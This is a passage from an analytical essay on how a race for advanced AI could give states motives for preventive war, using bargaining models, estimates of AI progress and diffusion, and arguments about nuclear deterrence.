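A leader can also hold off for much of its lead before attacking. In Bas and Coe's model the laggard has a fixed chance λ of catching up in each period. Let p₁ be the leader's chance of winning during its monopoly and p₂ its chance afterwards, and let c₁ and c₂ be what a war would cost the leader and the laggard in every period. The leader attacks if

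p₁ − c₁ + [δ/(1 − δ)]λ(p₁ − p₂) > 1 + [δ/(1 − δ)]λ(c₁ + c₂)

For very patient states this reduces to p₁ − p₂ > c₁ + c₂. The left side is the erosion, so this is the leader's rule with a fixed cost of war. For less patient states the likely length of the lead matters too. If the leader's chance of winning would fall from 0.9 to 0.5, each side's cost is 0.1 and the discount factor is 0.95, the leader attacks only if the laggard's chance of catching up is above about 5% a year, which means the lead is expected to last less than about nineteen years on average.

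When the laggard's chance of catching up rises over time, so does the value of attacking it. The leader may then prefer to put off war until the laggard is close to success, at the risk of waiting too long. Bas and Coe think this may help explain why the United States did not attack the Soviet Union during its atomic monopoly. In the late 1940s, American intelligence thought the Soviets would most likely have a bomb by 1953, but they tested their first in 1949. Bas and Coe concede that they cannot tell from the model whether this mattered more than the expected toll of a war or moral objections to it. Still, a leader that has not yet attacked may only be waiting, and a laggard that hides its progress makes it harder for the leader to decide when to attack.

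The leader also has a stronger motive to attack if it expects the laggard to overtake it, because the erosion can then be larger than the lead itself. Suppose a state has a 0.6 probability of winning a war today and expects this to fall to 0.3. It can get 0.48 by fighting now and keep at most 0.44 by waiting, so it attacks, even though its probability of winning is only 0.1 above even. Germany before 1914, as Fearon describes it, was in a similar position with respect to Russia.

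If the laggard had foreseen this when the odds were even, it would have wanted to attack first, because fighting then would have given it 0.40, against 0.32 from the war the leader would later start. This holds even though the leader's chance of winning rose by well below k, because k is the threshold for preferring war to the best available peace. Here the laggard is choosing between two wars, so it prefers the earlier one if the leader's odds are going to improve at all. A leader that expects to be overtaken is therefore most likely to be the attacker when it is already ahead and the laggard's earlier opportunity has passed.

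The lead may also make war less destructive. An AI system that could disable a rival's defences with little fighting would both reduce the destruction and improve the leader's odds. In the earlier example, a small, temporary lead gave neither state a motive to attack. If war during that lead would destroy only 5% of the benefits instead of 20%, the leader could get 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.665 by fighting, against at most 0.60 by waiting until the odds are even and war would again destroy 20%. The fall in the leader's chance of winning needed to motivate an attack drops from 0.25 to about 0.12.

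A temporary fall in the cost of war is not enough by itself to make a patient leader attack. With even odds throughout, the leader could get 0.475 by fighting while the cost is low and might keep as much as 0.60 by waiting, so it has reason to attack only if it also expects to lose strength. Timing seems to matter in civil wars too. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2009), in *Economic shocks and civil war*, found that a low cost of fighting can explain why civil wars follow sudden falls in income, but not why poor countries have more of them in general, because only a temporary fall in the cost creates an opportunity that will pass.

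War may also have become easier to wage in the Musket Wars. Muskets let attackers fight from a distance, and Europeans also brought potatoes, a durable food that made long raids possible. It is therefore hard to tell how much the northern tribes fought because they expected to lose their advantage and how much because fighting had become easier.

A laggard that foresees the leader's attack will often prefer to attack first, even though the earlier war destroys more. In the example with a small lead, it would get 0.285 from the leader's war and could get 0.40 by starting one earlier. But the laggard does better to wait if the lead is small enough and war during the lead is sufficiently less destructive. Suppose the leader's chance of winning rises only from 0.50 to 0.55 and will then fall to 0.30, while war destroys 5% of the benefits during the lead and 20% at other times. At its peak the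 leader can get about 0.52 by fighting and at most 0.44 by waiting, so it attacks. The laggard expects about 0.43 from that war and only 0.40 from starting one earlier, so it has no reason to strike first even though it foresees the attack.

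## How fast AI improves and how fast it spreads

Researchers measure how quickly AI improves and how many months separate the best models from their followers, but no government can look up the size of a coming shift in power (Δ) or how much of it will later erode (ε). To draw conclusions about war from the measurements, we have to convert those months into a chance of winning.

Suppose the leader is six months ahead. If AI capability doubles every six months, the leader's systems are twice as capable as the laggard's. If capability doubles every month, the same six months contain six doublings, so the leader's systems are 64 times as capable.

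Economists who model conflict often turn a ratio of strengths into odds with a contest function. If r is the ratio, the stronger side wins with probability

r^m/(1 + r^m)

The exponent m measures how much an advantage in strength counts in a fight. When m is 0, the outcome is a coin toss however lopsided the two sides are. When m is 1, a side that is twice as strong wins two times out of three. For two states that would otherwise be evenly matched, the leader's chance of winning rises above 0.5 by these amounts:

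| Capability ratio (r) | Δ if m = 0.25 | Δ if m = 0.5 | Δ if m = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| 16 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| 64 | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| 512 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.50 |

If a war destroys a fifth of what is at stake, the threshold k is 0.25. With a ratio of 64, Δ is well above k when m is 0.5 and just below it when m is 0.25. With a ratio of 2, Δ does not reach k in any column.

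Nobody knows the value of m, because no two states have fought with AI systems this far apart in capability. It is probably higher in a cyber campaign than in a land war, where troops and shells still matter a lot. It could be close to zero if AI cannot overcome nuclear forces. The value also depends on how capability is measured. If one measure doubles twice as often as another, its m must be half as large to describe the same war.

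Under this function, the faster capability doubles, the shorter the lead needed to produce a given Δ. If the sides start at even odds, Δ passes 0.25 once the leader is a three-to-one favourite, which takes about 1.6/m doublings. At m = 0.5 that is 3.2 doublings, or a lead of 19 months if capability doubles every six months and just over three months if it doubles monthly. At m = 0.25 the lead has to be twice as long.

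### An explosion that levels off

If AI systems took over AI research, capability might start to double every month. This is the idea behind an intelligence explosion. Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes a common test for it in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026). The test measures the return on research, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of the inputs to AI research. Once AI does all the research, better software also means more research labour. If the return is above 1, this feedback outweighs diminishing returns, and progress speeds up even with a fixed stock of chips. If it is below 1, the burst of progress dies out.

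In a simple version of this model, a return of 2 makes each doubling take about 71% as long as the last. If the first takes six months, the first five take about 17 months, and the sixth takes about one month. With a return of 0.8, each doubling takes 19% longer than the last. A six-month lead can therefore be worth one doubling or many, depending on a modest difference in a number that is hard to measure.

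One objection is that researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so extra labour soon has too few chips to work with. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that doubling the pace of progress through software alone requires algorithms to improve perhaps two to three times as fast, because overall capability also depends on training compute. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, research output grows with the square root of labour, so that speed-up takes four to nine times as much labour. Researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner, and Cotra roughly estimates that keeping progress at twice its old pace now takes about ten times the labour.

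On the same assumptions, a hundredfold increase in labour would make algorithms improve only about ten times as fast. That would slow an explosion but not rule out a dangerous power shift. On the bottleneck view that Davidson finds more plausible (*Updates from METR report*, 2026), compute caps the speed-up at several times today's pace. If capability had been doubling every six months and then sped up to a cap of five times that pace, a six-month lead would still be worth five doublings, which gives a Δ of 0.35 at m = 0.5.

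Another objection is that some algorithms help much only in very large training runs. In Davidson's hypothetical example, a design that makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient makes a run 100,000 times larger 4 times as efficient. Some of the algorithmic progress measured in the past could therefore have depended on growing compute, which would be absent in an intelligence explosion on fixed hardware. Davidson accepts the point but thinks the effect is small if companies compare each new model with one from a few months or a year earlier. In another hypothetical example, holding compute fixed reduces the measured yearly gain from about 3.3 times to 2.5 times.

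Suppose an explosion happens and then slows because researchers have found most of the large improvements their chips allow. The leader's capability doubles monthly for six months and then goes back to doubling every six months. The laggard follows the same path six months later.

The leader's AI is twice as capable as the laggard's when the leader's burst begins and 64 times as capable when it ends. Over the next six months the laggard has its own burst, and the ratio falls back to 2. Although the leader stays six months ahead throughout, its chance of winning at m = 0.5 rises from 0.59 to 0.89 and falls back to 0.59 within a year. It is above 0.75 for about seven months.

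The advantage might last longer if progress in software sped up progress in hardware. Hadshar, MacAskill and Davidson (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, distinguish feedback loops in software, chip technology and chip production. A leader whose software has stopped improving could use that software to design better chips and then to build more of them. The laggard would reach the same software six months later but have fewer or worse chips to run it on.

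### What could make a lead permanent

A leader might also grow so much faster than everyone else that catching up becomes impossible. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines this route to a decisive strategic advantage. Under ordinary exponential growth, two countries that grow at the same rate keep the same relative size for ever. The essay considers growth that speeds up as an economy gets larger, because advanced AI lets a country turn output into more labour, which produces more output. It uses the equation

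Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − aY₀t)

where Y₀ is a country's starting output and a sets the pace. Suppose one bloc starts with 60% of world output and the rest of the world with 40%. By the time the larger bloc has grown tenfold, the smaller has grown two and a half times, and the ratio between them has risen from 1.5 to 6. If nothing interrupts this, the larger bloc ends up with almost everything.

A leading country's starting share of world output matters because the countries left behind can trade with each other. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so on this model the countries that produce the rest could form a bloc and outgrow it. Forethought considers it plausible that a lead in AI would lift the American share above half. Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a comparable rise would take the United States to about 70%. The United States and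 its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

No country makes everything it needs, so cutting off trade would be expensive. In one of the essay's illustrations, every country's output temporarily falls to a third of its previous level. A leading country might accept that loss if its economy was about to start doubling at least once a year.

Copying is a harder problem for the leader, and Davidson is least certain about this part. Laggards can adopt what the leader had to invent, as Japan and China did during their years of rapid growth. To stop them, a government would have to block exports that its own companies want to make. Davidson also expects most of the new machines to be built abroad, because most of the world's factories and workers are there. If American AI systems taught German workers to build robots in German factories, the robots and the experience of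 making them would be in Germany. Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a concerted effort to keep the technology from spreading. This seems most likely to happen through a coalition that extends today's export controls on AI chips.

A leader could also take scarce resources before anyone else can reach them. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy hits the Earth, so a country that controlled the solar system would dominate economically. Forethought thinks that taking resources in space could make a lead permanent but might not create one, unless a country with a modest advantage on Earth could seize nearly all of them.

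The essay sets aside whether other countries would intervene militarily. If they foresaw being outgrown, they would be laggards facing a permanent shift, even though the leader had threatened nobody. They probably would see it coming, because output would have to double every couple of years before one country could pull far ahead.

### Is progress speeding up?

The best public evidence comes from two American developers. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist released a record of the company's pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed this loss as a shared measure of progress. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, analysed the 13 models in the data. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found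 that the logarithm of the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

The steep part of the curve may have a cause other than AI doing the research. In *gw's Shortform*, a series of comments on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied a backlog of human research and unused compute all at once. If so, the steep part is a one-time recovery and the curve should flatten. A few models over less than a year can't settle which explanation is right.

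Pretraining loss also misses much of what makes models useful. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that they scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. It attributes the gap largely to reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) makes the same criticism while publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that losses are also hard to compare between developers, because they depend on the data and on how each model splits up text. A rival government could therefore tell from these curves that a company is speeding up, but not how far ahead it is.

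The closest look at how fast AI capability is improving is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other developers' models.

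*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a blogger's page of comments begun in 2024) questions whether AI assistance explains why the pace of improvement in Anthropic's models doubled in late 2025. The pace for OpenAI's models had similarly doubled in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models, when AI agents were too weak to have caused it. Anthropic's doubling may reflect the same improvement in training, arriving later. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, also found an acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models in three of four measures. The fourth, which gives models only five attempts at a coding problem and no outside tools, showed none.

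Forecasts of AI progress differ. Cotra calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Davidson thinks METR's findings give moderate reason to expect an intelligence explosion, but calls one "far from inevitable".

For a laggard deciding whether to attack, the disputed question is more whether progress will keep speeding up than whether it already has. If the pace doubles once, a six-month lead grows from one doubling of capability to two, which at m = 0.5 raises Δ from 0.09 to 0.17, still below the threshold. If the pace doubles again, the same six months hold four doublings, which brings the capability ratio to 16 and Δ to 0.30.

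### How far behind the followers are

The gap between leading and following models is currently fairly short. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, give a rough measure of it because their capabilities are public. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long these models took to match earlier scores of the best proprietary ones. On 3 December 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, an American model, was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a typical lag of about 4.4 months, based on METR's data on the length of tasks AI can complete.

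By Mozilla's figures, the length of task that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so a lag of 4.4 months means they handle tasks about 1.74 times as long. If military strength followed this measure, the contest function would give a Δ of only 0.07 at m = 0.5. To reach the threshold of 0.25 with the same lag, closed models would have to improve about four times as fast. During a burst in which task length doubled every month, Kimi's 93-day lag would give a Δ of 0.24, just below the threshold, and Mozilla's 4.4-month lag would give 0.32, above it. A few weeks' difference in the lag hardly matters now, but during such a burst it could determine whether the laggard has a motive to attack.

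These lags may understate the real gap, because developers have stronger unreleased models. OpenAI's loss data include one such model, which Mowshowitz notes is a further step ahead of GPT-6.2, the company's best public model. The lags also compare open models with closed ones, which is not quite the same as comparing China with the United States. A state that matches its rival's best model but has far fewer chips can run fewer copies of it, and neither Raschka's measure nor Mozilla's captures this.

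Whether acceleration widens the gap depends on what causes the lag. If the laggard has to wait for a release, study it and train its own version, the delay is partly calendar time, and more doublings fit into it when progress is faster. But if the laggard's own AI also speeds up its research, the lag in months could shrink, leaving the ratio between the two sides' capabilities unchanged. Mozilla reports that the length of tasks open models can complete is doubling every 3.9 months, faster than for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months, though a burst of progress inside the leading companies would break the trend.

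Ideas spread through spying and hacking, but they also spread easily without theft. Forethought points out that OpenAI's announcement of o1, its first reasoning model, made similar systems much easier to build, just by showing that performance rose when the model used more computation on its answers. Rivals can also train their own models on the outputs of any model they can buy access to, and take apart any chip or robot they can buy.

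Developers already try to keep some of this knowledge to themselves. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's loss record would give competitors a clearer picture of the company's position. Secrets may become easier to keep if AI systems replace most human researchers, because fewer people would know anything worth leaking. Secrecy would make it harder for the laggard's government to tell how large a shift is coming.

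Chip controls can slow a laggard's catch-up even when secrecy fails and the leader's ideas leak within weeks, at least until the laggard can make enough chips of its own. They limit how many experiments it can run and how many AI systems it can put to work. This could matter more as AI takes over research, because a state with too few chips would then also have too few researchers.

### From better models to stronger forces

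A capable AI model can't help win a war until a military puts it to use. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of their effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. If militaries are slow to adopt AI, a sudden shift in military power might be unlikely.

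The effect of slow military adoption depends on what "slow" means. If both militaries need three years to field what their AI makes possible, the shift in power comes three years later but is just as large, and the side that is behind in AI can still attack just before it happens.

Slow adoption shrinks the power shift when forces adopt new AI gradually. Suppose each side can replace only some of its equipment at a time, so its military strength reflects its AI capability averaged over the previous two years on a logarithmic scale. In the example of the explosion that levels off, the capability ratio still peaks at 64, but the ratio of military strength peaks at just under 5, because the laggard gets the new AI before the leader has finished rebuilding its forces around it. At m = 0.5, the leader's chance of winning rises only from 0.59 to 0.69.

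This protection is weaker against weapons that need little new equipment. *Demonstrating Restraint* lists devastating cyberattacks and highly effective influence operations that powerful AI might make possible, and a state could launch either from the data centres it already has. New aircraft or missile defences would need factories and take years to build. A short lead in AI is therefore more dangerous if software alone can do serious damage to a rival's forces.

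The laggard might also adopt faster than the leader. If its models are six months behind but it takes six months less to field them, the leader has no military advantage. A government worried about falling behind could invest in faster adoption instead of preparing to attack. Unlike a crash programme to build better models, this would not depend on matching the leader's research.

### Which side gains a motive

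How fast AI improves and how fast it spreads together determine both Δ and ε. The grid below assumes two states that start out evenly matched, an m of 0.5, a threshold of 0.25 and militaries that can use new AI immediately. Under slow progress, capability doubles every six months, while under fast progress it doubles every month for six months and then returns to the slower pace. The laggard follows the leader's path either six months or two years later.

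| | Fast diffusion: laggard six months behind | Slow diffusion: laggard two years behind |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow progress** | Δ = 0.09, ε = 0. Neither side has a motive. | Δ = 0.30, ε = 0. The laggard has a motive. |
| **Fast progress** | Δ = 0.39, ε = 0.30. Both have a motive, and the laggard can act sooner. | Δ = 0.46, ε = 0.16. The laggard has a motive. |

The leader has reason to attack only when progress is fast and the laggard soon catches up. With a two-year lag, the leader still loses some of its advantage when the laggard has its own burst of progress, but it remains 16 times as capable as the laggard and can keep most of its gains by bargaining.

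When both progress and diffusion are slow, the laggard's motive to attack is weaker than the grid suggests. Even if the laggard made no progress, the leader would need two years to build a two-year lead, and the leader could make large concessions during that time. By the test for gradual shifts, war is certain only if governments discount the future by about 3% a year or less.

If AI spreads faster than the grid assumes, a burst can be safe. If the laggard were only two months behind, the ratio would never exceed 4 and Δ would peak at 0.17, so neither side would have a motive to attack. The leader's motive is a danger at intermediate lags, which are long enough for the leader to gain a large advantage and short enough for it to expect to lose that advantage.

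Restricting the spread of AI has opposite effects on the two sides. Lengthening the laggard's delay from six months to two years removes the leader's reason to attack but gives the laggard a larger loss to prevent. When a burst of progress is coming, lengthening the delay from two months to six can give both sides a reason to attack that neither had before. Slowing the burst reduces Δ whether the delay is two months or six.

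All of these results depend on m. If m is 0.25 instead of 0.5, only the laggard still has a motive to attack, and only where progress is fast and diffusion is slow. If m is 1, all the motives in the grid remain. Better measurements of AI progress would make the ratios more precise, but they would not show how much a given ratio matters in a war.

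## What nuclear weapons do to the size of the shift and the cost of a strike

In a war between the United States and China, the losing side could still destroy the winner's cities with nuclear weapons. A state has a second-strike capability if enough of its nuclear weapons would survive an attack for it to retaliate. As long as it has one, a rival can't safely conquer it, however good the rival's other forces are. The contest function leaves this out because it models war as a trial of strength that the stronger side usually wins.

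In *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution* (2025), a chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that AI, even superintelligence, is unlikely to change this. If he is right, even a large lead in AI gives a state little chance of conquering a nuclear rival, so Δ is small where a state's survival is at stake. An all-out war would also destroy too much to be worth starting.

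### Why a lead in AI might not defeat a nuclear state

Nuclear weapons let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first beating its army. Fearon's example is North Korea, which has a tiny economy and about 7% of the population of the United States. Before the nuclear age, such a state would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless it had a strong ally. Today the United States has thousands more warheads than North Korea but still can't safely invade. Its advantage also hasn't given it any noticeable power to stop North Korea's weapons programme. An AI lead that made the United States richer or improved its drones would add to advantages that already achieve little against North Korea.

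A state could escape retaliation only if its first strike destroyed nearly all of its rival's nuclear weapons or its defences stopped nearly all of them. Fearon considers both very unlikely.

A disarming first strike would have to destroy submarines, launchers on trucks, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at almost the same time. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right in an operation nobody can rehearse. Suppose the target has 100 submarines and launchers in total, and the attack has an independent 99% chance of destroying each one. The chance of destroying them all is 37%. At 99.9% each, it rises to 90%, but one surviving submarine could be enough for a devastating reply. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads.

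Better AI would raise these chances, but the attacker would also need to know how high they were. Fearon doubts that even AGI could reliably estimate them without real tests.

Edward Geist, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, supports this conclusion with an argument from computer science. *More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin, 2025), a review of Geist's book, explains why more sensors may not reveal where all the enemy's forces are. Some of the data may be wrong or planted by the enemy, and analysts can't tell from the data alone which parts to ignore. Many arrangements of forces can also fit the same data. Working out the true arrangement from many kinds of sensor, a task called sensor fusion, requires computing power that grows faster than the amount of data, so the answer could arrive far too late to use.

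Lin points out that this result applies to the worst case, and that approximate answers often take much less computing. An approximate answer could be enough on an ordinary battlefield, but it is less useful for a disarming strike, where missing one submarine can mean failure. Typical cases may be easier than the worst case, but the target has a strong incentive to make the attacker's problem as hard as it can. Winter-Levy also considers the problem very hard, but is unsure whether it is intractable, as Geist says.

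### How the target can respond

Many countermeasures are cheap and don't require advanced AI. A state can hang netting over roads, build decoy launchers or move its real launchers faster. A commander can choose between plans by tossing a coin in private, and no AI could predict the result before the order goes out. AI can also help the side that is hiding. A review in Insight Turkey describes Geist's idea of "fog-of-war machines", which combine deepfakes, false signals and radar deception to mislead an enemy's sensors.

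A state can protect its nuclear command systems from hacking by air-gapping them, or cutting them off from outside networks. Even a successful cyberattack would probably disable them only temporarily, so Fearon thinks the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. Some states have also planned for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may order retaliation if a nuclear attack destroys the country, and the Soviet Union built a system to retaliate automatically.

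Missile defence is also vulnerable to countermeasures. Interceptors have less than 30 minutes to stop warheads travelling at about 20 times the speed of sound, and decoys often cost less than interceptors. Even perfect missile defence wouldn't stop a bomb delivered another way. Russia is developing a nuclear-powered torpedo called Poseidon, apparently in part because of concern about American missile defences. A state could also smuggle small nuclear bombs into its rival's cities, much as Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack airfields.

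Fearon accepts that AI could still harm nuclear states. The first state to use it well on the battlefield could seize marginal territory that its rival would not risk a nuclear war to keep. Early use of drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, and better targeting could help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. Fearon also accepts that a sudden lead in cyber operations could give a state a large conventional advantage until its rivals develop countermeasures. He has no answer to an AI that could brainwash a country's leaders, though he considers this fanciful.

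Fearon's other concession is that each side may expect the other to strike during a crisis. He worries about this more than about a planned first strike, which he thinks a leader is unlikely to launch just because its odds have improved. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), once first strikes become more feasible, every nuclear power has to assume that it is more likely to lose its weapons. Some of the remedies are dangerous too. A state that lets lower-ranking officers launch its weapons is harder to disarm but more likely to start a war by accident.

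### The case that AI could end retaliation

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of advantage that AI might bring. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its rivals in many ways but would still have to fear their nuclear weapons. A cyberweapon that suddenly destroyed a country's power grid and other infrastructure might provide such dominance. A state with a "strategic monopoly" would no longer have to fear retaliation. Fearon's argument is compatible with the first kind of advantage but not the second.

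Hendrycks and colleagues suggest several routes to a strategic monopoly, including sensors that make the ocean "transparent" enough to reveal submarines, the ability to locate every mobile launcher, and effective missile defence. Fearon's countermeasures apply to each of these, and Hendrycks and colleagues themselves note that the American missile-defence programme of the 1980s failed to produce a reliable shield. Their stronger point is that superintelligence could speed up all military research at once, and some of the resulting weapons may be ones nobody has imagined.

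*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* makes a related objection to Fearon, who doubts the value of trying to define an intelligence that we can't conceive of. It argues that something can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. The paper suggests that humans asking whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear state may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. This argument is a good reason to doubt any confident list of what AI cannot do, but it does not show how likely a disarming weapon is.

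Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, builds the end of retaliation into a formal model. Two states race to deploy AGI, and if it escapes control, both suffer the same catastrophe whichever of them deployed it. The cost of that catastrophe is therefore the same for the state that goes first and the state that waits, so it drops out of the choice between them. Each prefers to go first once the value of AGI exceeds

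I/[(1 − 2S)π]

where I is the cost of deploying it, π is the chance that it works as intended and S is the share of the benefits that goes to the other state. Tan calls the conditions in which states deploy AGI even though they expect to lose by it the "suicide region".

Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a state that holds back avoids the catastrophe. The damage from a nuclear war therefore deters a first strike. If we ignore the cost of mounting the strike, a 90% chance of disarming the rival makes it worthwhile only if the gain from success is more than about 11% of the loss from failure. With a 99% chance, the gain needs to be only about 1% of that loss. Tan argues that the AGI race has no such restraint, because there is "no credible threat of a second strike".

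But the model assumes this. It sets S near zero because it assumes the first state to get AGI would dominate the other completely. If a secure nuclear arsenal let the second state keep 40% of the benefits, the value needed to justify going first would be five times as high. At 50%, neither state would have any reason to rush. Tan proposes a treaty to share the benefits, but if Fearon is right, nuclear weapons already have part of the same effect.

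### Whether the target has time to adapt

The two sides differ mainly over whether a nuclear state can restore its ability to retaliate as fast as AI erodes it. Fearon assumes that a threatened state will notice the danger and respond in time. Hendrycks and colleagues allow that a breakthrough could come too suddenly for that, and in Tan's model the second state cannot respond. Winter-Levy also thinks the critical question is how fast AI progresses relative to adaptation.

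Filling the oceans with sensors or building a national missile shield would take years and leave plenty of evidence for a rival to see. But software that finds mobile launchers in satellite images a state already has could be nearly invisible to its rival. In the earlier example of an intelligence explosion that levels off, the leader's chance of winning stayed above 0.75 for only about seven months. That is too short to build a missile shield, but it might be long enough to find launchers in existing images.

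There have been windows like this before. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the United States was at times good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow channels to reach the open ocean. According to Winter-Levy, the tracking was never good enough for a disarming strike.

Even if a breakthrough were real, the leading country's government would have to trust it before acting on it. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official who took part in the same interview, asks whether a president would believe an AI system's report of where all of China's nuclear weapons were. If the report were wrong, the country could lose its cities. A president might trust a system that had been right about many other military questions, but the rival would have time to adapt while the system built up that record.

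### The two views in the bargaining model

War between equals is never worthwhile if it would destroy more than a third of what is in dispute, and an all-out nuclear war would destroy far more than that. But this limit is based on the assumption that war would be as destructive after the shift as before it. That would no longer be true if AI allowed the leader to disarm its rival.

Suppose all-out nuclear war destroys 90% of the value today, and the leader would be sure to win any war after the shift. Suppose also that a successful disarming strike would destroy only 2% of it, while a failed one would lead to the loss of everything. The table extends Powell's comparison to these invented numbers.

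| After the shift | Most the leader can get by fighting | Laggard, all-out war before the shift | Most the laggard can keep by waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retaliation survives | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Disarming strike works 90% of the time | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Disarming strike always works | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

If the laggard can still retaliate, even certain victory is worth almost nothing to the leader, so the leader can't credibly threaten war to gain more. If AI makes disarming strikes perfectly reliable, the laggard does slightly better by starting an all-out war while it still has its weapons than by waiting. With these numbers, that happens only if the leader's strike would be at least 97% reliable. Below that threshold, a good first-strike capability still greatly weakens the laggard's bargaining position.

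Analysts also disagree about how to count a partial success. If AI let the United States destroy 90% of a rival's weapons, many academics would say the remaining 10% could still do unacceptable damage. A second school, which has long influenced American policy, sees a huge difference between losing two cities and losing twenty. Its members would assign a lower d to such a war, which would make the leader's threats more credible.

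### Why small strikes stay tempting

A laggard that fears losing its deterrent could sabotage the leader's data centres, an option between all-out war and doing nothing. The threat of such sabotage also underlies the deterrence regime that Hendrycks and colleagues call mutual assured AI malfunction. Because the attack destroys little directly, its main danger is that it could lead to nuclear war.

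Suppose a limited strike destroys 2% of the value in dispute and has a 5% chance of escalating until all of it is destroyed. The expected loss is about 7%, so d is 0.07 and k is about 0.075. If the strike could settle the dispute permanently, an evenly matched laggard would have reason to attack once it expected the leader's chance of winning to rise above about 0.575. The 5% is illustrative because nobody has a reliable estimate of this risk.

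The target also has some control over the risk of escalation. Fearon compares nuclear crises to auctions in which states bid by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so a weaker state can outbid a stronger one if it cares more about what is at stake. If the target could raise the risk from 5% to 20%, k would rise to 0.28. If the risk were above about 31%, no shift between equals would justify the strike.

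Sabotage usually delays a programme without settling anything. Suppose the laggard now gets half the benefits but expects only a smaller share w once the leader's advantage arrives. If the strike postpones that loss by T years, it pays when

(1 − d)[w + (0.5 − w)(1 − δ^T)] > w

With d at 0.07 and a discount factor of 0.95, the strike has to buy at least this much time:

| Share the laggard expects after the shift (w) | Delay needed |
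|---|---|
| 0.45 | 22 years |
| 0.40 | 7 years |
| 0.20 | 1 year |
| 0.02 | about 3 weeks |

If Fearon is right and the laggard would lose only some marginal territory, sabotage has to delay the leader for decades to be worth a 5% risk of nuclear war. If the laggard expects to lose nearly everything, a delay of a few weeks is enough. The laggard will act on what it believes, even if that is wrong. The calculation leaves out any deal in which the leader credibly promises the laggard a larger share. Such a deal would lengthen the delay needed to justify sabotage.

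### Where the arithmetic weakens

These figures treat total destruction as the loss of only what is in dispute, but a nuclear war would destroy much more. Suppose the two states' combined losses would be ten times the value of what they are fighting over. In the version of the model with fixed costs, patient states fight only if the shift exceeds their combined expected cost. A 5% risk of nuclear war adds 0.5 to that cost, and the direct damage brings the total to 0.52, which is more than any possible shift between equals. If the risk were only 1%, the total would be 0.12 and a strike could be worthwhile. The risk may be that low for marginal territory, because the target is less likely to start a nuclear war over something minor.

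The arithmetic also assumes that rulers would rather accept a bad settlement than see their country destroyed. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red", which implied that losing to an adversary was worse than risking nuclear war. The United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that states might take that risk again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, especially if the rival's AI were clearly going through an intelligence explosion.

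If a regime sees defeat as no better than destruction and expects to fall if it waits, waiting is worth nothing to it. Even the 0.05 that all-out war offers in the table is better, and no level of destruction short of total loss will deter the regime. Fearon thinks Kim Jong Un might be willing to launch missiles if he believed he was losing power. Such a regime is also more dangerous to attack, because it might mistake limited sabotage for the start of an attempt to overthrow it.

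## The leader's case for striking while ahead

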